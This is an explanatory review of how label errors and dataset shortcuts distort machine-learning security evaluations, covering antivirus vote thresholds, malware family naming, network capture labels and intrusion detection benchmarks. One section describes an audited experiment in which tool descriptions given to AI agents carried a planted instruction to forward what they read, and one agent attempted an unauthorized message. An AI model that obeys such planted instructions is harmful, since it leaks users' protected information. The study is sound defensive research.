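Few security labels are as certain as those in a membership inference test. Malware labels usually come from a vote among antivirus engines. For network attacks, researchers often build a test network, launch scripted attacks at recorded times, and label the traffic by time and address. They know which attacks they launched, but harmless traffic in the same time window can be mislabeled, and the script contains only attacks they thought to include.

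Labels for vulnerable code often come from bug-fix commits, which are recorded changes that repair a flaw. Researchers label the changed functions as vulnerable before the commit and safe after it, but a commit may also change unrelated functions, and the repaired code may contain another flaw. Expert reports name the files or network addresses that analysts have tied to an attack. These reports are based on close study, but they can take months to appear and cover only the cases analysts chose to investigate. Researchers increasingly ask a language model to read a file or log and choose the label. This is inexpensive, but if the detector being tested is a similar model, both may make the same mistakes.

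### How antivirus votes become a label

VirusTotal does not decide whether a file is malicious. It returns a count, such as 34 detections from 72 engines, and the user has to interpret it. *McNdroid* (2026), which describes a dataset of Android apps, turns the count into a label as follows:

1. Look up how many engines flagged the app.
2. If none did, label the app benign.
3. If four or more did, label it malware.
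4. If one, two or three did, discard it as ambiguous.

Researchers do not agree on how many detections a file needs before it is labelled malicious. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes another Android dataset, also recommends four, based on earlier experiments with different thresholds, while Joyce and colleagues required five for EMBER2024. In *Measuring and Modeling the Label Dynamics of Online Anti-Malware Engines* (2020), Zhu, Shi and colleagues surveyed 115 papers that used VirusTotal. Of the 93 that explained how they processed the results, 82 used a threshold, and 50 of those required only one detection to call a file malicious.

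Discarding the ambiguous apps makes the test easier than real use. *Towards a Fair Comparison and Realistic Evaluation Framework of Android Malware Detectors* (2022) calls such apps greyware and points out that any deployed detector will have to classify them. Suppose a detector correctly classifies 98% of clear apps and 70% of ambiguous ones, and one app in ten is ambiguous. Its accuracy in use is 0.9 × 98% + 0.1 × 70% = 95.2%, but its accuracy on a test without the ambiguous apps is 98%. Its error rate in use is therefore 4.8%, more than twice the 2% measured in the test.

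The doubtful files are also where a new detector could help most, because the existing engines disagree about them. In *AndroTruth*, Bai, Zhang and colleagues collected Android malware that experts had identified in published reports, then looked up how many VirusTotal engines flagged each file. At least 42 engines flagged every file in the Cookiethief family. Counts ranged from 3 to 33 for the Necro family and from 0 to 44 for Gigabud. The four-step rule would drop a Necro file with three detections from the test and include a Gigabud file with none as benign. If a detector correctly flagged that Gigabud file, the result would be counted as a false positive.

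*MALET & Katalina* (2026) reports the same problem for macOS, where some files with no detections were later linked to malicious behavior. Its dataset therefore labels an undetected file as probably benign only if other evidence, such as where the file came from, supports trusting it.

### How verdicts change

Zhu and colleagues measured how stable antivirus engines' verdicts are. They had VirusTotal rescan 14,423 Windows program files every day for more than a year. Users had first submitted the files on August 31, 2018, and about half had at least one detection. The 65 engines changed their verdicts 2.57 million times. About two-thirds of these changes were part of brief glitches, in which an engine switched its verdict and switched back the next day. Most changes followed an update to the engine, but in 15% of them the engine had the same version and update date before and after the change,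 and the researchers could not explain why the verdict differed.

Of the files that every engine passed on the first day, 81% later received at least one malicious verdict. But a combined label based on a threshold can stay the same through many of these changes, because one engine's new detection may offset another's withdrawn one. The next table shows how often the combined label changed during the year.

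| Engines needed to call a file malicious | Always benign | Always malicious | Label changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 49% | 42% |
| 2 | 48% | 49% | 3% |
| 40 | 53% | 16% | 30% |

Any threshold from 2 to 31 detections kept the share of changing labels below 10%, but the most popular threshold in the survey, one detection, was among the least stable. Yet 104 of the 115 papers used only a single snapshot of the results.

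A stable label can still be wrong. To test correctness, Zhu and colleagues used files that they knew to be malicious or benign but that the engines had never seen. They made 120 new malware files by obfuscating four known pieces of ransomware, which means scrambling the code to make it hard to analyze while keeping it working. They also made 80 benign files by obfuscating two harmless programs, and compiled or collected another 156 benign programs without obfuscation. Thresholds of 2 to 15 detections worked well when the benign files were not obfuscated. But about a quarter of the engines flagged more than 70% of the obfuscated benign files. With those files, reaching 95% precision took a threshold of about 45 to 55, which caught only around half the malware. These figures are rough because the samples came from very few original programs. Still, legitimate companies also obfuscate software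 to protect it from copying, and a threshold of four detections could label that software as malware.

The best threshold also changes over time. *Maat* (2020) tested several labeling rules against hand-labeled Android apps between July and November 2019. For recent apps, thresholds of three or four engines gave more accurate labels than a threshold of one or of half the engines, but the accuracy of these fixed thresholds fluctuated even within those four months. VirusTotal does not rescan old files automatically, so two files in the same dataset may have verdicts from different years. *LAMDA* (2025), which updated the VirusTotal data for more than a million Android apps, found that some apps once labeled malware now count as benign.

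### Engines that vote together

A vote among engines is most informative when their mistakes are independent. If four engines each wrongly flagged 1% of benign files, independently, all four would flag only one benign file in 100 million. If the four were copies of one product, they would all flag one in 100.

Zhu and colleagues found 16 engines in five groups whose members gave nearly identical verdicts. The largest group had six engines, and on average any two of them had almost the same day-by-day verdicts for 98% of the files. One mistake shared by this group would be enough to pass a threshold of four. Zhu and colleagues recommend treating such votes as redundant and giving them less weight.

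Some of these engines belong to the same company or license the same technology. The EMBER2024 rule of five unrelated products is meant to address this by excluding known links through licensing, acquisition or public data-sharing agreements. But known links may explain only part of the agreement between engines. In *Rank-1 Similarity Matrix Decomposition For Modeling Changes in Antivirus Consensus Through Time*, Joyce, Raff and Nicholas (2022) analyzed 25 million scan reports from 2006 to 2016 and found that direct links, such as one engine copying another, explained less of the agreement than researchers had assumed. They also found that the relationships changed greatly over time. Zhu and colleagues caution that an engine that follows another may not be copying it, since both may be responding to the same outside blacklist at different speeds.

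### What label errors do to a score

Suppose a share e of the test labels is wrong, and these errors are independent of the model's. With two classes, the model's output matches the recorded label when both are right or both are wrong. If the model's true accuracy is a, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

If a model is 99% accurate and 3% of the labels are wrong, its measured accuracy is 0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03, or 96.1%. Most of the apparent errors are errors in the labels, and even a perfect model would score 97%. If the tester knows the label error rate, e, they can calculate the model's true accuracy as a = (measured accuracy − e)/(1 − 2e).

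A low false positive rate is much more sensitive to bad labels. Let u be the share of files labeled benign that are really malware, f the model's true false positive rate and r its recall. If the model detects the mislabeled malware as often as any other, then

measured false positive rate = f(1 − u) + r × u

Suppose a detector flags 0.1% of benign files and 95% of malware, and 1% of the files labelled benign are actually malware. Its measured false positive rate is then about 1.05%, roughly ten times the true rate, and about 90% of the apparent false alarms are mislabelled malware. A tester who wants to confirm a false positive rate of 1 in 10,000 therefore needs benign labels that are wrong even less often than that.

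Faulty labels can also make a score too high. This happens when the training and test labels come from the same source, because the model may learn the source's mistakes and repeat them in the test, where they count as correct. Let k be the model's accuracy on correctly labeled cases, and let c be the share of mislabeled cases on which it repeats the wrong label. Then

measured accuracy = k(1 − e) + c × e

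true accuracy = k(1 − e) + (1 − c) × e

Measured accuracy is too high whenever the model reproduces more than half of the wrong labels. Suppose 3% of the labels are wrong, and the model matches 99% of the correct labels and 90% of the wrong ones. It scores 98.7% but is right 96.3% of the time. A model that reproduces every label, right or wrong, scores 100% but has a true accuracy of 97%. The test score alone is not enough to tell which case applies. Some label errors are also deliberate. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) demonstrated in *Weaponizing Ground Truth* that attackers can manipulate label sources.

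### Automatic family names against expert reports

Bai and colleagues' AndroTruth dataset shows how often automatic labels share the same mistakes. It contains 8,172 malicious Android apps from 187 families, with family names taken from 276 reports by 42 security companies and independent analysts. A report qualified only if it named the family and identified the exact file. Bai and colleagues compared these names with the output of AVClass2 and ClarAVy, two programs that combine many antivirus engines' names for a file into one. Joyce and colleagues used ClarAVy to name the malware families in EMBER2024.

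When ClarAVy named a family, it matched the expert name 62.9% of the time. AVClass2 matched 57.5% of the time, and the single engine Kaspersky 44.8%. Even when ClarAVy and AVClass2 agreed, they were wrong nearly a third of the time. Of the 7,243 apps that both programs named, both were correct for 55.7% and both gave the same wrong name for 25.4%, which Bai and colleagues call "misleading consensus".

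The researchers then trained two existing classifiers on labels from each source and always scored them against the expert names. Both classifiers reached about 97% accuracy when trained on expert labels and about 60% when trained on ClarAVy's labels.

They also tested whether the pattern of errors mattered or only the number. For one classifier, they changed expert labels at the rate at which Kaspersky's names conflicted with them:

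| Training labels | Accuracy against expert names |
|---|---|
| Expert names | 97% |
| Wrong families chosen at random | 81% |
| Wrong families chosen to follow Kaspersky's usual confusions | 54% |
| Kaspersky's actual names | 45% |

Random labeling mistakes partly cancel out during training, but the classifier learns consistent ones. If Bai and colleagues had also used Kaspersky's names for the test, many of these mistakes would have counted as correct answers.

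These results concern family names, which are harder to get right than the malicious or benign label, and every app in the dataset is malware. Some of the conflicts are also only differences in naming. On a measure that ignores names and checks only whether apps from the same family are grouped together, the classifiers trained on ClarAVy's labels scored 86% to 87%, compared with 97% for those trained on expert labels. *Android Malware Family Labeling Perspectives from the Industry* also found that naming systems often disagree on the same input and that their results change over time.

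The expert reports can also be wrong. Kaspersky and IBM gave the same file different family names, and the researchers could not tell which was right. They discarded four files because of such conflicts. Analysts may also have consulted the same antivirus tools that the study was checking, in which case their names are not fully independent of the tools' labels.

### Missing attackers in network captures

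Cobalt Strike is a commercial tool for simulating attacks, but criminals also use it to control infected computers. *Multi-View Fusion for Encrypted C2 Detection* (Nguyen-Huu, Phan and Nguyen-An, 2026) studied whether a model could recognize Cobalt Strike's encrypted traffic. The researchers used 62 recordings of network traffic from a public malware research site, each from a post whose title mentioned Cobalt Strike. The recordings contained 17,577 encrypted connections. The researchers labeled a connection as attack traffic if it went to one of 160 addresses that the site had listed as belonging to attackers, and as benign otherwise.

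In 20 of the 62 recordings, no encrypted flow went to any listed address, so every flow got a benign label. The researchers checked for a bug in their labeling code and found none. For 16 of these 20, the site had listed addresses but no encrypted flow reached them, while three had no listed addresses and one had incomplete data. The attackers may have used a different type of connection, or the listed addresses may have belonged to an earlier stage of the attack. Across all the recordings, the researchers could confirm only 83 of the 160 listed addresses from the encrypted traffic.

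One of the 20 recordings supplied 1,626 flows, all labelled benign, which made up 45% of one cross-validation fold. The main model's precision was 48% on that fold and at least 86% on the others. If some of the recording's flows went to an unlisted attacker, some of the model's apparent false positives were correct detections and 48% understates its precision, but the labels can't show whether any did.

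Label errors in this dataset also come in clusters, because each address determines the label of every flow sent to it. The 9,688 attack flows went to only about 80 addresses. Nguyen-Huu and colleagues found 13 addresses labeled benign in the same small address blocks as known attackers. Those 13 addresses received 1,960 flows, or 11.2% of the dataset. Hosting companies rent neighboring addresses to unrelated customers, so many of these labels may be right, and 11.2% is an upper limit for this one source of error. But the best combination of models beat the best single model by only 0.022 in F1, and label errors could explain a difference that small.

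### A label that depended on the experiment

Labels for AI agents, which are language models that can use software tools, raise another problem. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their earlier experiment on four such agents, which had tools for tasks such as reading an internal note or sending a message. In the treatment conditions, the tool descriptions included an instruction to forward what the agent had read, while the control condition used descriptions without it. The experiment was supposed to measure whether this instruction made the agents leak information.

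The grading program had access to the experimental condition. If the descriptions contained the planted instruction and the agent used at least two tools, the program could record a successful attack, even if the user's task required those tools. It counted the same behavior as benign in the control condition. The planted instruction therefore appeared to cause attacks partly because the program used the instruction's presence to decide what counted as an attack.

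Ahmed and Abbas rebuilt the labels from what each agent did, without using the condition. The 10,200 rows of results were repeats of 180 distinct requests. The original program had labeled 70 of these requests as successful attacks or hijack attempts, but 58 were authorized tasks that the agent had completed normally. Ten others could not be interpreted, one was a harmless failure, and one was a real attempt to send a message without permission. In a separate category for leaks of protected data, the relabeling confirmed three of the four original cases.

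The researchers propose a simple test for this type of error. Let B be the agent's recorded behavior, T₀ and T₁ two experimental conditions, and g the rule that assigns the label. The rule should satisfy

g(B, T₀) = g(B, T₁)

so that changing only the condition never changes the label. The original rule failed for 31 requests. The program had passed its ordinary software tests because one of them contained the same mistaken assumption as the grader. Passing the new test does not make a rule correct, since a program that called every run benign would also pass. It rules out only a direct dependence on the condition.

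### Checking and repairing labels

The most direct check is to examine a random sample by hand. If analysts find 12 wrong labels among 400, the estimated error rate is 3%, with a standard error of about 0.9 percentage points. Joyce, Raff and Nicholas note that one malware file can take hours. The sample needs cases where the model and label agree as well as cases where they disagree. Checking only the disagreements saves time and finds the label errors that lower the score, but misses those that the model has learned to repeat. For some software flaws, a tester can confirm the label by running an exploit.

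Delayed labeling gives engines and analysts time to find malware they missed at first. The wait was 30 days for EMBER2024, but *Marked for Disruption* (2021), a study of how criminals deliver malware, used VirusTotal results from three to four years after the original data collection, because engines can take months or years to flag a file. In AndroTruth, only about 11% of the apps appeared in an expert report within 30 days of their first submission to VirusTotal, and 28% took more than a year.

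Zhu and colleagues found that waiting did little to make individual engines' verdicts stable, but the verdicts can still improve. In their test with known malware, the engines detected more of it on the last day than on the first. They recommend scanning each file on three consecutive days to remove brief glitches.

Several reviewers can catch one person's mistakes if they label independently, without seeing the model's output or each other's answers. Ahmed and Abbas had 96 agent runs labeled by two reviewers who were not told the experimental condition. The reviewers agreed with each other on all 96 but disagreed with the researchers' corrected rule on four. One of the four was the unauthorized message, which the reviewers labeled a successful attack and the rule classified as only an attempt. The disagreement was about what should count as success, so adding reviewers who apply the same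 definition would not resolve it.

When researchers are unsure which labeling rule is right, they can report results under several. *McNdroid* includes the raw number of detections for each app, so others can rescore detectors with a stricter threshold, such as ten, and check whether their ranking changes. They cannot test a threshold below four, because the dataset leaves out apps with one to three detections. If a dataset keeps those apps, testers can also report the share of them that a detector flags. Even without reliable labels for these apps, that share shows how many extra alarms the detector would raise in use.

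## Is the model detecting attacks or something else in the data?

Even when every label is correct, a detector can match the labels for the wrong reason. If researchers take their benign apps from one store and their malicious apps from another, a model can score well by distinguishing the stores, without learning anything about malware. The link between store and label is a spurious correlation, or shortcut, which is a pattern that predicts the label in the dataset but has nothing to do with the security property of interest.

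Spurious correlations often come from sampling bias, where the collected data do not represent the cases the model will be used on. Data leakage is a different fault, where the model is trained or tuned with information it would not have in use. For example, a developer may compute word weights or scaling factors on the whole dataset before splitting it, so that the test cases affect the model's training inputs. Near-copies of one case may also end up on both sides of the split. A developer can fix leakage by separating the data more strictly, but fixing sampling bias usually requires different data.

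### Why a random split hides shortcuts

Take a rule that flags every app from store A and passes everything else. Its performance depends only on where the apps come from:

recall = P(store A | malicious)

false positive rate = P(store A | benign)

Suppose 95% of the malicious apps in a dataset come from store A and 95% of the benign ones from store B. A rule that labels every app from store A malicious and every app from store B benign then has a recall of 95%, a false positive rate of 5% and an accuracy of 95%. A random split keeps these proportions the same in the training and test data, apart from chance, so the rule scores about as well on the held-out test set. But it catches no malware for someone who installs apps only from store B, and it flags every benign app for someone who uses only store A.

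If a model is detecting something other than attacks, a larger test set from the same data only narrows the confidence interval around a misleading score. Cross-validation doesn't reveal the problem either, because every fold comes from the same data. Using a realistic base rate to calculate precision doesn't correct it, since the calculation is valid only if the recall and false positive rate from the test still hold in use.

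### Ten pitfalls in 30 papers

In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) described ten pitfalls and examined how common such faults are in published research. They checked 30 papers from the previous ten years of four leading security conferences. The study appeared at the USENIX Security Symposium in 2022. The table gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present, as reported in their shorter version of the study, *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security* (2024).

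| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Fully present |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling bias | The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Label inaccuracy | The ground truth is wrong or unstable | 10% |
| Data leakage (the paper's "data snooping") | Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| Spurious correlations | The model separates the classes by unrelated artifacts | 20% |
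| Biased parameter selection | Researchers tune settings or thresholds on the test data | 10% |
| Inappropriate baseline | Researchers compare the new method with too few others, or none | 20% |
| Inappropriate performance measures | The measure ignores the needs of the application | 33% |
| Base-rate fallacy | Researchers ignore the rarity of attacks when interpreting results | 10% |
| Lab-only evaluation | Researchers test only in a laboratory and do not discuss the practical limits | 47% |
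| Inappropriate threat model | Researchers ignore attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |

Counting partial cases, every paper had at least three of the pitfalls, sampling bias affected 90% of the papers, and data leakage affected 73%. Threat models, lab-only evaluation and performance measures were each a problem in more than half. The papers discussed only 22% of the instances the reviewers found.

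Two reviewers read each paper independently and then discussed it with a third person present. Their ratings before discussion agreed well, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.832 (1 is perfect agreement, and the researchers considered values above 0.8 reliable). When the reviewers were in doubt, they decided in the paper's favor. The 20% figure for spurious correlations may therefore be too low, because reviewers often could not tell whether a model relied on one if its developers had not tried to explain its decisions.

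Arp and colleagues also surveyed 135 researchers who had written the reviewed papers. The 49 who replied had worked on 13 of the 30 papers. All of them agreed that their own paper might have at least one pitfall, and they named 2.77 on average. Of the 49, 92% agreed that lab-only evaluation is frequent in security papers, and 69% said the same of sampling bias. On average, 63% agreed with the reviewers' findings. They were less sure whether leakage is easy to avoid, with 44% neither agreeing nor disagreeing.

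The review covers papers that use machine learning prominently, and the researchers acknowledge some bias in how they chose them. They received no reply about 17 of the papers, and the authors who did reply may have been more sympathetic to the criticism. Counting pitfalls also can't show how much any paper's results would change without them. Some pitfalls are hard to avoid, since researchers often cannot launch real attacks on a working network.

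*Chasing Shadows* (Evertz, Risse and colleagues, 2025), a later review of research on large language models, found similar faults. It checked 72 papers from 2023 and 2024 against a new list of nine pitfalls, and every paper had at least one. Data leakage was present, partly present or likely in 65% of the papers, and spurious correlations in 31%. Most of these cases were only "likely", because few model providers disclose their training data. To measure the effect of leakage, the researchers added 20% of the test data to the fine-tuning data (fine-tuning is further training on a specific task). This raised F1 on vulnerability detection by about 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost in proportion to the amount leaked.

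### Shortcuts in four well-known datasets

Arp and colleagues ran experiments in four areas of security to see how much the pitfalls matter. They chose each area because some of the team had published in it.

The first used AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps from 18 sources. About 80% of the apps in AndroZoo come from Google Play, but among apps flagged by at least ten antivirus engines, about 70% come from Chinese app stores. A researcher who ignores this will end up with a dataset in which most of the benign apps come from Google Play and most of the malicious ones come from Chinese stores.

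The researchers built two datasets with the same 10,000 benign apps from Google Play. They added 1,000 malicious apps from two Chinese stores to one dataset and 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play to the other. They then trained a linear classifier on each, using the features of two published detectors, Drebin and Opseqs.

| Measure | Drebin, Chinese malware | Drebin, Google Play malware | Opseqs, Chinese malware | Opseqs, Google Play malware |
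|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 99.4% | 98.0% | 97.2% | 94.8% |
| Precision | 96.8% | 93.0% | 82.2% | 71.3% |
| Recall | 96.4% | 84.6% | 88.3% | 73.4% |

With Drebin's features, the classifier missed 3.6% of the malware in the first dataset and 15.4% in the second. Accuracy barely changed because only one app in 11 was malicious. The web address play.google.com was one of the five features that counted most towards a benign verdict, which suggests that the classifier was partly recognizing which store an app came from.

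Google Play malware may be harder to detect, but that is unlikely to explain the whole drop in recall. Drebin detected Chinese malware easily only when all the benign apps came from somewhere else. In another experiment, the researchers trained and tested it on apps from a single store, and recall was 80.1% for one Chinese store and 76.2% for the other, both lower than the 84.6% for Google Play.

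In the second experiment, the researchers examined VulDeePecker, a neural network designed to detect vulnerabilities in source code. Its dataset has 39,757 code snippets, of which 26% contain a vulnerability involving a buffer, a fixed-size block of memory. The researchers noticed that some buffer sizes appeared almost entirely in safe code. For example, of 116 buffers with a size of 32, 115 were in safe snippets. They then trained the network and used an explanation method to find the ten tokens (pieces of code) that contributed most to each classification. These often included brackets and commas, which are common in both safe and vulnerable code, and generic number tokens, which often stood for buffer sizes.

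A linear classifier that counted sequences of three tokens did better than VulDeePecker with one-eighteenth as many parameters. At a false positive rate of 2.9%, its recall was 96.3%, compared with 81.8% for VulDeePecker. Their ROC-AUCs were almost the same, at 0.986 and 0.984. The linear classifier ignores the order of the sequences it counts, so its success suggests that spotting certain combinations of tokens is enough to do well on this dataset.

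VulDeePecker's preprocessing supports this suspicion. It replaces numbers with generic tokens and cuts each snippet to 50 tokens, so the input often doesn't show how large a buffer is or whether the data will fit. In those cases, a correct verdict has to rest on something else. The network could not have used the size 32 directly, though, and the skewed buffer sizes don't prove what it relied on.

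The third experiment was on identifying programmers from their code. The data came from the 2017 Google Code Jam, a contest in which 204 programmers each solved the same eight problems. Contestants work against the clock, and most paste a personal template into every file, including code the solution never uses. Files in the training and test sets therefore share long passages that have little to do with how the programmer solved the problem.

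The researchers removed this unused template code from the test files only, and the accuracy of two leading attribution methods dropped by 48%, which shows how heavily the original models relied on the templates. When the researchers also removed it from the training files and retrained the models, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original results. This smaller drop is a better guide to how well the methods can identify programmers without the templates, and it suggests that they still do so fairly well.

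The fourth experiment compared a neural network called Kitsune with a simple count of packets. Kitsune computes 115 features for each packet and passes them to a set of autoencoders, which are networks trained to reproduce normal input. They reproduce unusual input poorly. The test data were a 119-minute recording of a small Wi-Fi network with three PCs and nine smart devices, including a simulated infection by Mirai, malware that takes over such devices. The packet rate changes sharply when the infection starts, after 74 minutes. Benign traffic also seems to stop at that point, which suggests that the recording may have been pieced together.

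The simple method counts packets over a sliding ten-second window. From a stretch of clean traffic it takes the quartiles Q1 and Q3, the counts that a quarter and three-quarters of the windows fall below, and flags any packet whose window has a count outside the range

Q1 − 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1) to Q3 + 1.5 × (Q3 − Q1)

| Detector | ROC-AUC | Recall at a false positive rate of 0.1% | Recall with no false positives |
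|---|---|---|---|
| Kitsune | 0.968 | 88.2% | 87.3% |
| Packet count | 0.998 | 99.6% | 99.6% |

The result shows that this recording is too easy a test to justify a complex detector. It does not show that Kitsune fails on other attacks. Arp and colleagues also do not claim that counting packets would catch Mirai on a real network, where the attack would probably be a tiny part of the traffic.

### Shortcuts in newer intrusion detection data

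Several studies from 2026 found that newer datasets have similar problems. *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (Roy and Minu, 2026) examined 3.6 million network flows (records of exchanges between two machines) from an Internet of Things test network. In six of the seven attack categories, 99.5% of the attack flows came from one machine. The dataset's creators had also first recorded a set of purely benign traffic, then each type of attack in its own period. A model could therefore do well by learning the attacker's address or the dates of the attacks.

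Roy and Minu trained four kinds of model on different sets of features. The attack traffic came in 126 capture files, and they kept each file entirely in either the training or the test set. They scored the models by macro-F1, the plain average of the F1 for attacks and the F1 for benign traffic:

| Features | Boosted trees | Random forest | Neural network | Linear model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 75 except timestamps | 88.4% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 89.9% |
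| Same, without device addresses | 88.1% | 89.1% | 88.7% | 89.3% |
| Traffic behavior only | 92.6% | 92.6% | 92.6% | 90.6% |
| Traffic behavior and timestamps | 99.3% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 90.6% |

Removing the addresses alone made almost no difference. Scores rose when the researchers also removed port numbers and protocol fields, which they think had made the models rely on details of the test network. The rise is uncertain, however, because most scores varied by six to eight percentage points across the three random splits.

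The timestamps had a clearer effect. Boosted trees using only behavior detected 36% of one attack, in which the attacker intercepts traffic by posing as another device. Adding timestamps raised this to 99.5%. A decision tree can isolate the days when an attack took place and then look for unusual traffic on those days. The linear model gives each timestamp a single weight, so it cannot pick out scattered periods, and its score did not change.

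Some malware contacts its operator through ordinary-looking domain name lookups. Three of the four models found 28% of these lookups when given all 75 features but none when given only behavioral features, a failure that the average scores obscured. Roy and Minu conclude that the models had memorized the attacker's address. But the behavior-only set also leaves out ports and protocol fields, so the comparison doesn't show that the address was responsible.

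In industrial control systems, a model can take a shortcut by learning to tell recordings apart instead of detecting attacks. Ozbek, El-Khatib and Yang (2026), in *Recording-Aware Evaluation of Multimodal OT Intrusion Detection*, studied a dataset from a test system with a simulated chemical reactor. One recording has 52 hours of normal operation, and another has 21 hours with 32 labeled attack actions. Sensors and logs captured activity on the supervising computer, activity on the controller, network messages, and physical measurements such as those a plant operator would watch.

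The researchers trained an anomaly detector on part of the normal recording and tested whether its scores could distinguish the two recordings using only data from before the first attack. For the three computer and network views, the ROC-AUC was between 0.944 and 0.998. A separate classifier, trained to identify which recording the data came from, reached 1.000 on these views. The detector could therefore score well on the benchmark even if the attacks left no trace in the data.

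They then measured how much this affected the results. They kept the detector and the attack periods the same and changed only the benign data used for comparison, taking it first from the normal recording and then from quiet periods in the attack recording. The difference is

gap = ROC-AUC across recordings − ROC-AUC within the attack recording

With one-minute periods, the gap was about 0.42 for network messages and 0.16 for physical measurements. Since ROC-AUC can't exceed 1, network messages scored at most 0.58 within the attack recording, not much better than chance. Network messages were the best single source across recordings, but physical measurements were the best within one. A company choosing which sensors to buy could therefore have drawn the wrong conclusion from the usual test.

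Part of the gap may also come from lasting effects of the attacks that nobody labeled, which would make the quiet periods in the attack recording look abnormal and lower the score. Ozbek and colleagues excluded five minutes around each attack, and widening this to 15 minutes changed the gap by less than 0.01, but neither window would remove effects that last for hours. They also could not find enough moments when the reactor was in the same state in both recordings to tell how much of the gap came from its operating conditions.

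The effect was much smaller in a second industrial dataset, HAI. Across 12 comparisons the gap ranged from −0.06 to 0.07, and for two of the four attack files its sign depended on the choice of normal recording. Separate recordings do not always inflate a score, so a tester has to measure the effect for each dataset.

Other work points to how researchers produce this kind of data. *CAN We Trust Your Results?* (2026), a study of intrusion detection in cars, notes that artifacts can arise when researchers record attacks on a stationary vehicle or on a laboratory bench. *Frequency-Domain Mixing Data Augmentation for Malicious Traffic Detection* (2026) reports several shortcuts and a great deal of near-identical traffic in two widely used network datasets. It attributes this partly to poor experimental design and partly to the regularity of network protocols, which better recording would not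 remove.

### Testing for shortcuts

The easiest check is to run a very simple model on the same data. If a packet count or a linear classifier does as well as a neural network, the test can't show that the network has learned anything deeper. But if the simple model does poorly, that doesn't prove the dataset is free of shortcuts. In Roy and Minu's experiment, a linear model gained nothing from the timestamps, while boosted trees used them to reach 99.3%.

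Testers can also remove a suspect feature. Removing it only from the test data measures how much the existing model relies on it, while removing it from the training data too and retraining measures how well a model can do without it. Other features may still carry the same information, as the device addresses showed.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Bias in the Shadows*, suggest finding suspects before training any model. For each field X in a network packet, they measure its association with the label Y by adjusted mutual information:

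AMI = (I − E[I]) / (max(H(X), H(Y)) − E[I])

Here I is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the field reduces uncertainty about the label, and H is the uncertainty in the field or the label on its own. E[I] is the mutual information expected by chance if the labels were shuffled. A score near 0 means no more association than chance, and 1 is the maximum. Wang and colleagues applied this method to 19 public datasets. A field with a high score needs inspection but isn't necessarily a shortcut, because a genuine sign of an attack would also score highly. The method can also miss a shortcut that depends on a combination of two fields if neither is informative alone.

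A third approach is to split the data by source, so that all the cases from one store, device or recording fall on the same side. For boosted trees trained without device addresses, Roy and Minu measured a recall of 80% when they kept capture files whole and 94% when they split flows at random. The random split let the model train on flows from the same sessions as the test flows. This leakage did not show up in macro-F1, which was about 88% under both splits because the random split also produced more false alarms.

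Splitting by source exposes only shortcuts that differ between sources. It did not expose the timestamp shortcut, because separate capture files of the same attack came from the same period. Comparing attacks with benign data from the same source, as Ozbek and colleagues did, tests for such shortcuts more directly, but it requires recordings that contain both.

Testing on a second dataset is harder still, and the results are often poor. In *Assessing Generalisation Capability of Machine Learning Models for Intrusion Detection* (2026), a random forest had an accuracy of 95.08% on one dataset and 99.79% on another, but below 40% when trained on either one and tested on the other. *BRIDGE and TCH-Net* (2026) describes a test in which a model is trained on all but one of five datasets and tested on the one left out. F1 was between 0.59 and 0.68 for four of the datasets and 0.31 for the fifth.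 That fifth dataset had supplied about 28% of the training data, so leaving it out also gave the model much less to learn from.

In *Cross-Domain Generalization Failure in Lightweight Intrusion Detection Models for IIoT Networks*, Hakim, Uddin and Anich (2026) investigated why intrusion detection models fail on networks they weren't trained on. They trained four small models on data from one industrial network and tested them on two others, Gotham and WUSTL. They replaced exact port numbers with four broad categories because earlier research had found that models could detect attacks in a popular dataset from the destination port alone. The models' F1 scores were 0.97 on the original network, 0.18 to 0.28 on Gotham, and 0.09 to 0.13 on WUSTL.

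The port categories had become the new shortcut. One model was a decision tree whose most influential feature marked traffic with no destination port. This applied to 40.5% of the attack traffic in the training data, but only 0.42% on Gotham and 0.09% on WUSTL. On WUSTL, the tree detected 97.6% of attacks, but its accuracy was 7.8%. Since 7.3% of the traffic there was malicious, the tree must also have flagged about 99% of the benign traffic.

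A model can also score low on a second dataset because that network has different attacks, labels or recording tools, so a low score doesn't prove that the model learned a shortcut. WUSTL, for example, lacks four of the 16 features that Hakim and colleagues used, so they filled these in with zeros. Some of the loss may also be easy to repair. After the researchers added 14,805 labeled examples from Gotham to the training data, the decision tree's F1 on Gotham rose from 0.17 to 0.64, although one of the neural networks did not improve.

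Explanation methods try to show which features a model relies on. *In Search of netUnicorn* (2023) describes a successful use of one such method, Trustee, which approximates a trained model with a decision tree that people can read. The trees for four different models had the same top branches, which pointed to a shortcut based on the time-to-live field, a counter that limits how far a packet can travel. The researchers collected new data to remove the shortcut, trained again, and found another. After a second round of collection, the trees showed no obvious shortcuts. The researchers also used LIME and SHAP, two methods that score the features behind individual predictions, but did not consider their evidence sufficient on its own.

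Explanation methods work less well when the tester doesn't know what to look for. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted shortcuts, such as a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, in X-rays and photographs of dogs. They trained models on the altered images and confirmed that the models relied on the planted signal. Testers could use explanations to confirm a visible shortcut they already suspected, but the explanations were less effective for the blur. When the tester had only images without the signal, the explanations did not reliably distinguish a faulty model from a sound one. Some methods also highlighted the planted signal in models that did not use it.

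The researchers then asked 200 people to judge models with the help of explanations. None of the methods helped participants find shortcuts unless they had been told that there might be some. Even then, only one method helped, and only when the signals were visible. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes another way to compare explanations from faulty and sound models, and argues that some methods may detect unknown shortcuts after all.

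Both studies concern explanations of neural networks, and the first used only images. Explanations may be easier to interpret in security data, because many features have names. An analyst who sees play.google.com among the top features of a malware detector will know what it means. But VulDeePecker's most important tokens were brackets and generic numbers, and Arp and colleagues found the explanations hard to interpret even though they suspected a shortcut.

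### When a shortcut is a valid signal

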